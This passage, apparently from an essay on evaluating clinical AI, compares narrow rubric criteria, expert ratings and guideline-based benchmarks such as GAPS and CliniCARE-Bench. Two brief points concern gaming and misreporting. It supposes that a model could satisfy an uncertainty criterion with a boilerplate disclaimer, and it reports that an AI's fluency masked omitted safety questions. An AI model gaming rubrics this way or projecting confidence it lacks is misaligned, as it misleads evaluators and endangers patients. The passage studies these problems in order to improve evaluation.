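The consultation study is a good argument for narrow criteria. On the general questionnaire, AI co-clinician came fairly close to the physicians on differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms (73% against 84%), and on the management plan (82% against 90%). The scenario rubrics showed larger gaps in detecting warning signs (67% against 87%) and in physical examination (51% against 73%). In the depression scenario, the system failed to screen properly for self-harm. An actor who found the conversation warm and well organised could easily miss that omission if no criterion covered it.

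Shah and colleagues cite a 1998 study which found that experts' general ratings of medical students had better construct validity than case-specific checklists and were more reliable from one case to another. This is probably because experienced examiners notice things that checklists leave out, such as whether a student asked questions in a sensible order.

Shah and colleagues respond that AI systems are not like students. In their study, physicians spoke less fluently about conditions they were less sure of, so their fluency was some evidence of competence, but the AI system stayed articulate even when it left out important questions. If AI systems in general do this, fluency will distort general ratings of AI more than general ratings of people, and checks for dangerous omissions are worth having even if they cover only part of what makes a consultation good.

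Narrow criteria may still omit what experts value. Shah and colleagues list aspects of clinical judgment that are hard to define in advance, including humility under uncertainty and consistent priorities. An evaluator can write "mentions uncertainty" as a criterion, but a model could meet it by adding the same disclaimer to every answer. A criterion that required the model to express uncertainty only where warranted would be closer to what physicians mean, but they would probably agree less often about whether a response met it.

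Their unstable angina scenario shows how the choice of criterion affects the verdict. Unstable angina is chest pain from reduced blood flow to the heart and can precede a heart attack. AI co-clinician routinely ended the conversation early and insisted that the patient go to the emergency room, but wouldn't recommend specific tests, such as an electrocardiogram. It would pass a criterion about urging emergency care and fail one about next steps. Physicians might agree on both verdicts and still disagree about whether the consultation was good.

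Evaluators can use narrow criteria to check for errors and omissions that almost all physicians consider serious, and separately report several experts' overall ratings of each response. If a model improves on the criteria but not on the overall ratings, the criteria may be missing something that experts value.

### Clinical guidelines as the standard

Evaluators could also take their standard from clinical guidelines, which professional bodies write after reviewing the evidence. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that turns a guideline into questions and rubrics. The first release has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria based on a US guideline for lung cancer. The paper reports 90% agreement with clinicians and a kappa of 0.77 in its validation.

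Guidelines have advantages over the opinion of the individual physician who writes a rubric. They are public, so anyone can check a disputed criterion against the text. A guideline committee has also already settled some disagreements about values. For example, a recommended interval between scans for a small lung nodule reflects a judgment about how many needless scans are acceptable to catch one cancer early. A grader who applies that interval doesn't have to make the judgment again.

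Scoring answers against a guideline moves the disagreement to the committee that wrote the guideline, so it no longer appears in the evaluation's results. Graders might agree perfectly on whether an answer follows the guideline even if half the profession thinks the guideline is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish construct validity from content validity, which requires the test items to be a fair sample of some defined body of material. Content validity presupposes that users accept that material as the right definition of what the test measures. A guideline-based score can therefore show that a model follows the guideline, but only people who accept the guideline can treat the score as a measure of good care.

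GAPS also includes few uncertain cases. Of its 92 questions, 68 ask for facts or explanations, 17 ask for a decision that the guideline supports, and only seven require reasoning where the evidence is incomplete. Chen and colleagues excluded scenarios that the evidence didn't support at all. GPT-5 scored 0.68 on the supported decisions but 0.45 on the seven uncertain cases, which are too few to measure its ability precisely. Experienced physicians have the most to add in these uncertain cases, but would also be most likely to disagree about them.

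CliniCARE-Bench also uses published standards, but it keeps the unresolved cases and gives them their own verdicts. Chatrath and colleagues found that all 16 systems they tested tended to be overconfident. The systems gave definite answers to cases that should have been left open more often than they left open cases that had a definite answer. A benchmark limited to questions a guideline can settle would not have revealed this.

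A guideline specifying which symptoms call for an ambulance could give physicians less reason to disagree about what a man whose chest feels tight should do. They would still have to decide whether a model's answer of "see a doctor soon" conveys that advice, and a guideline written for clinicians is unlikely to settle that.
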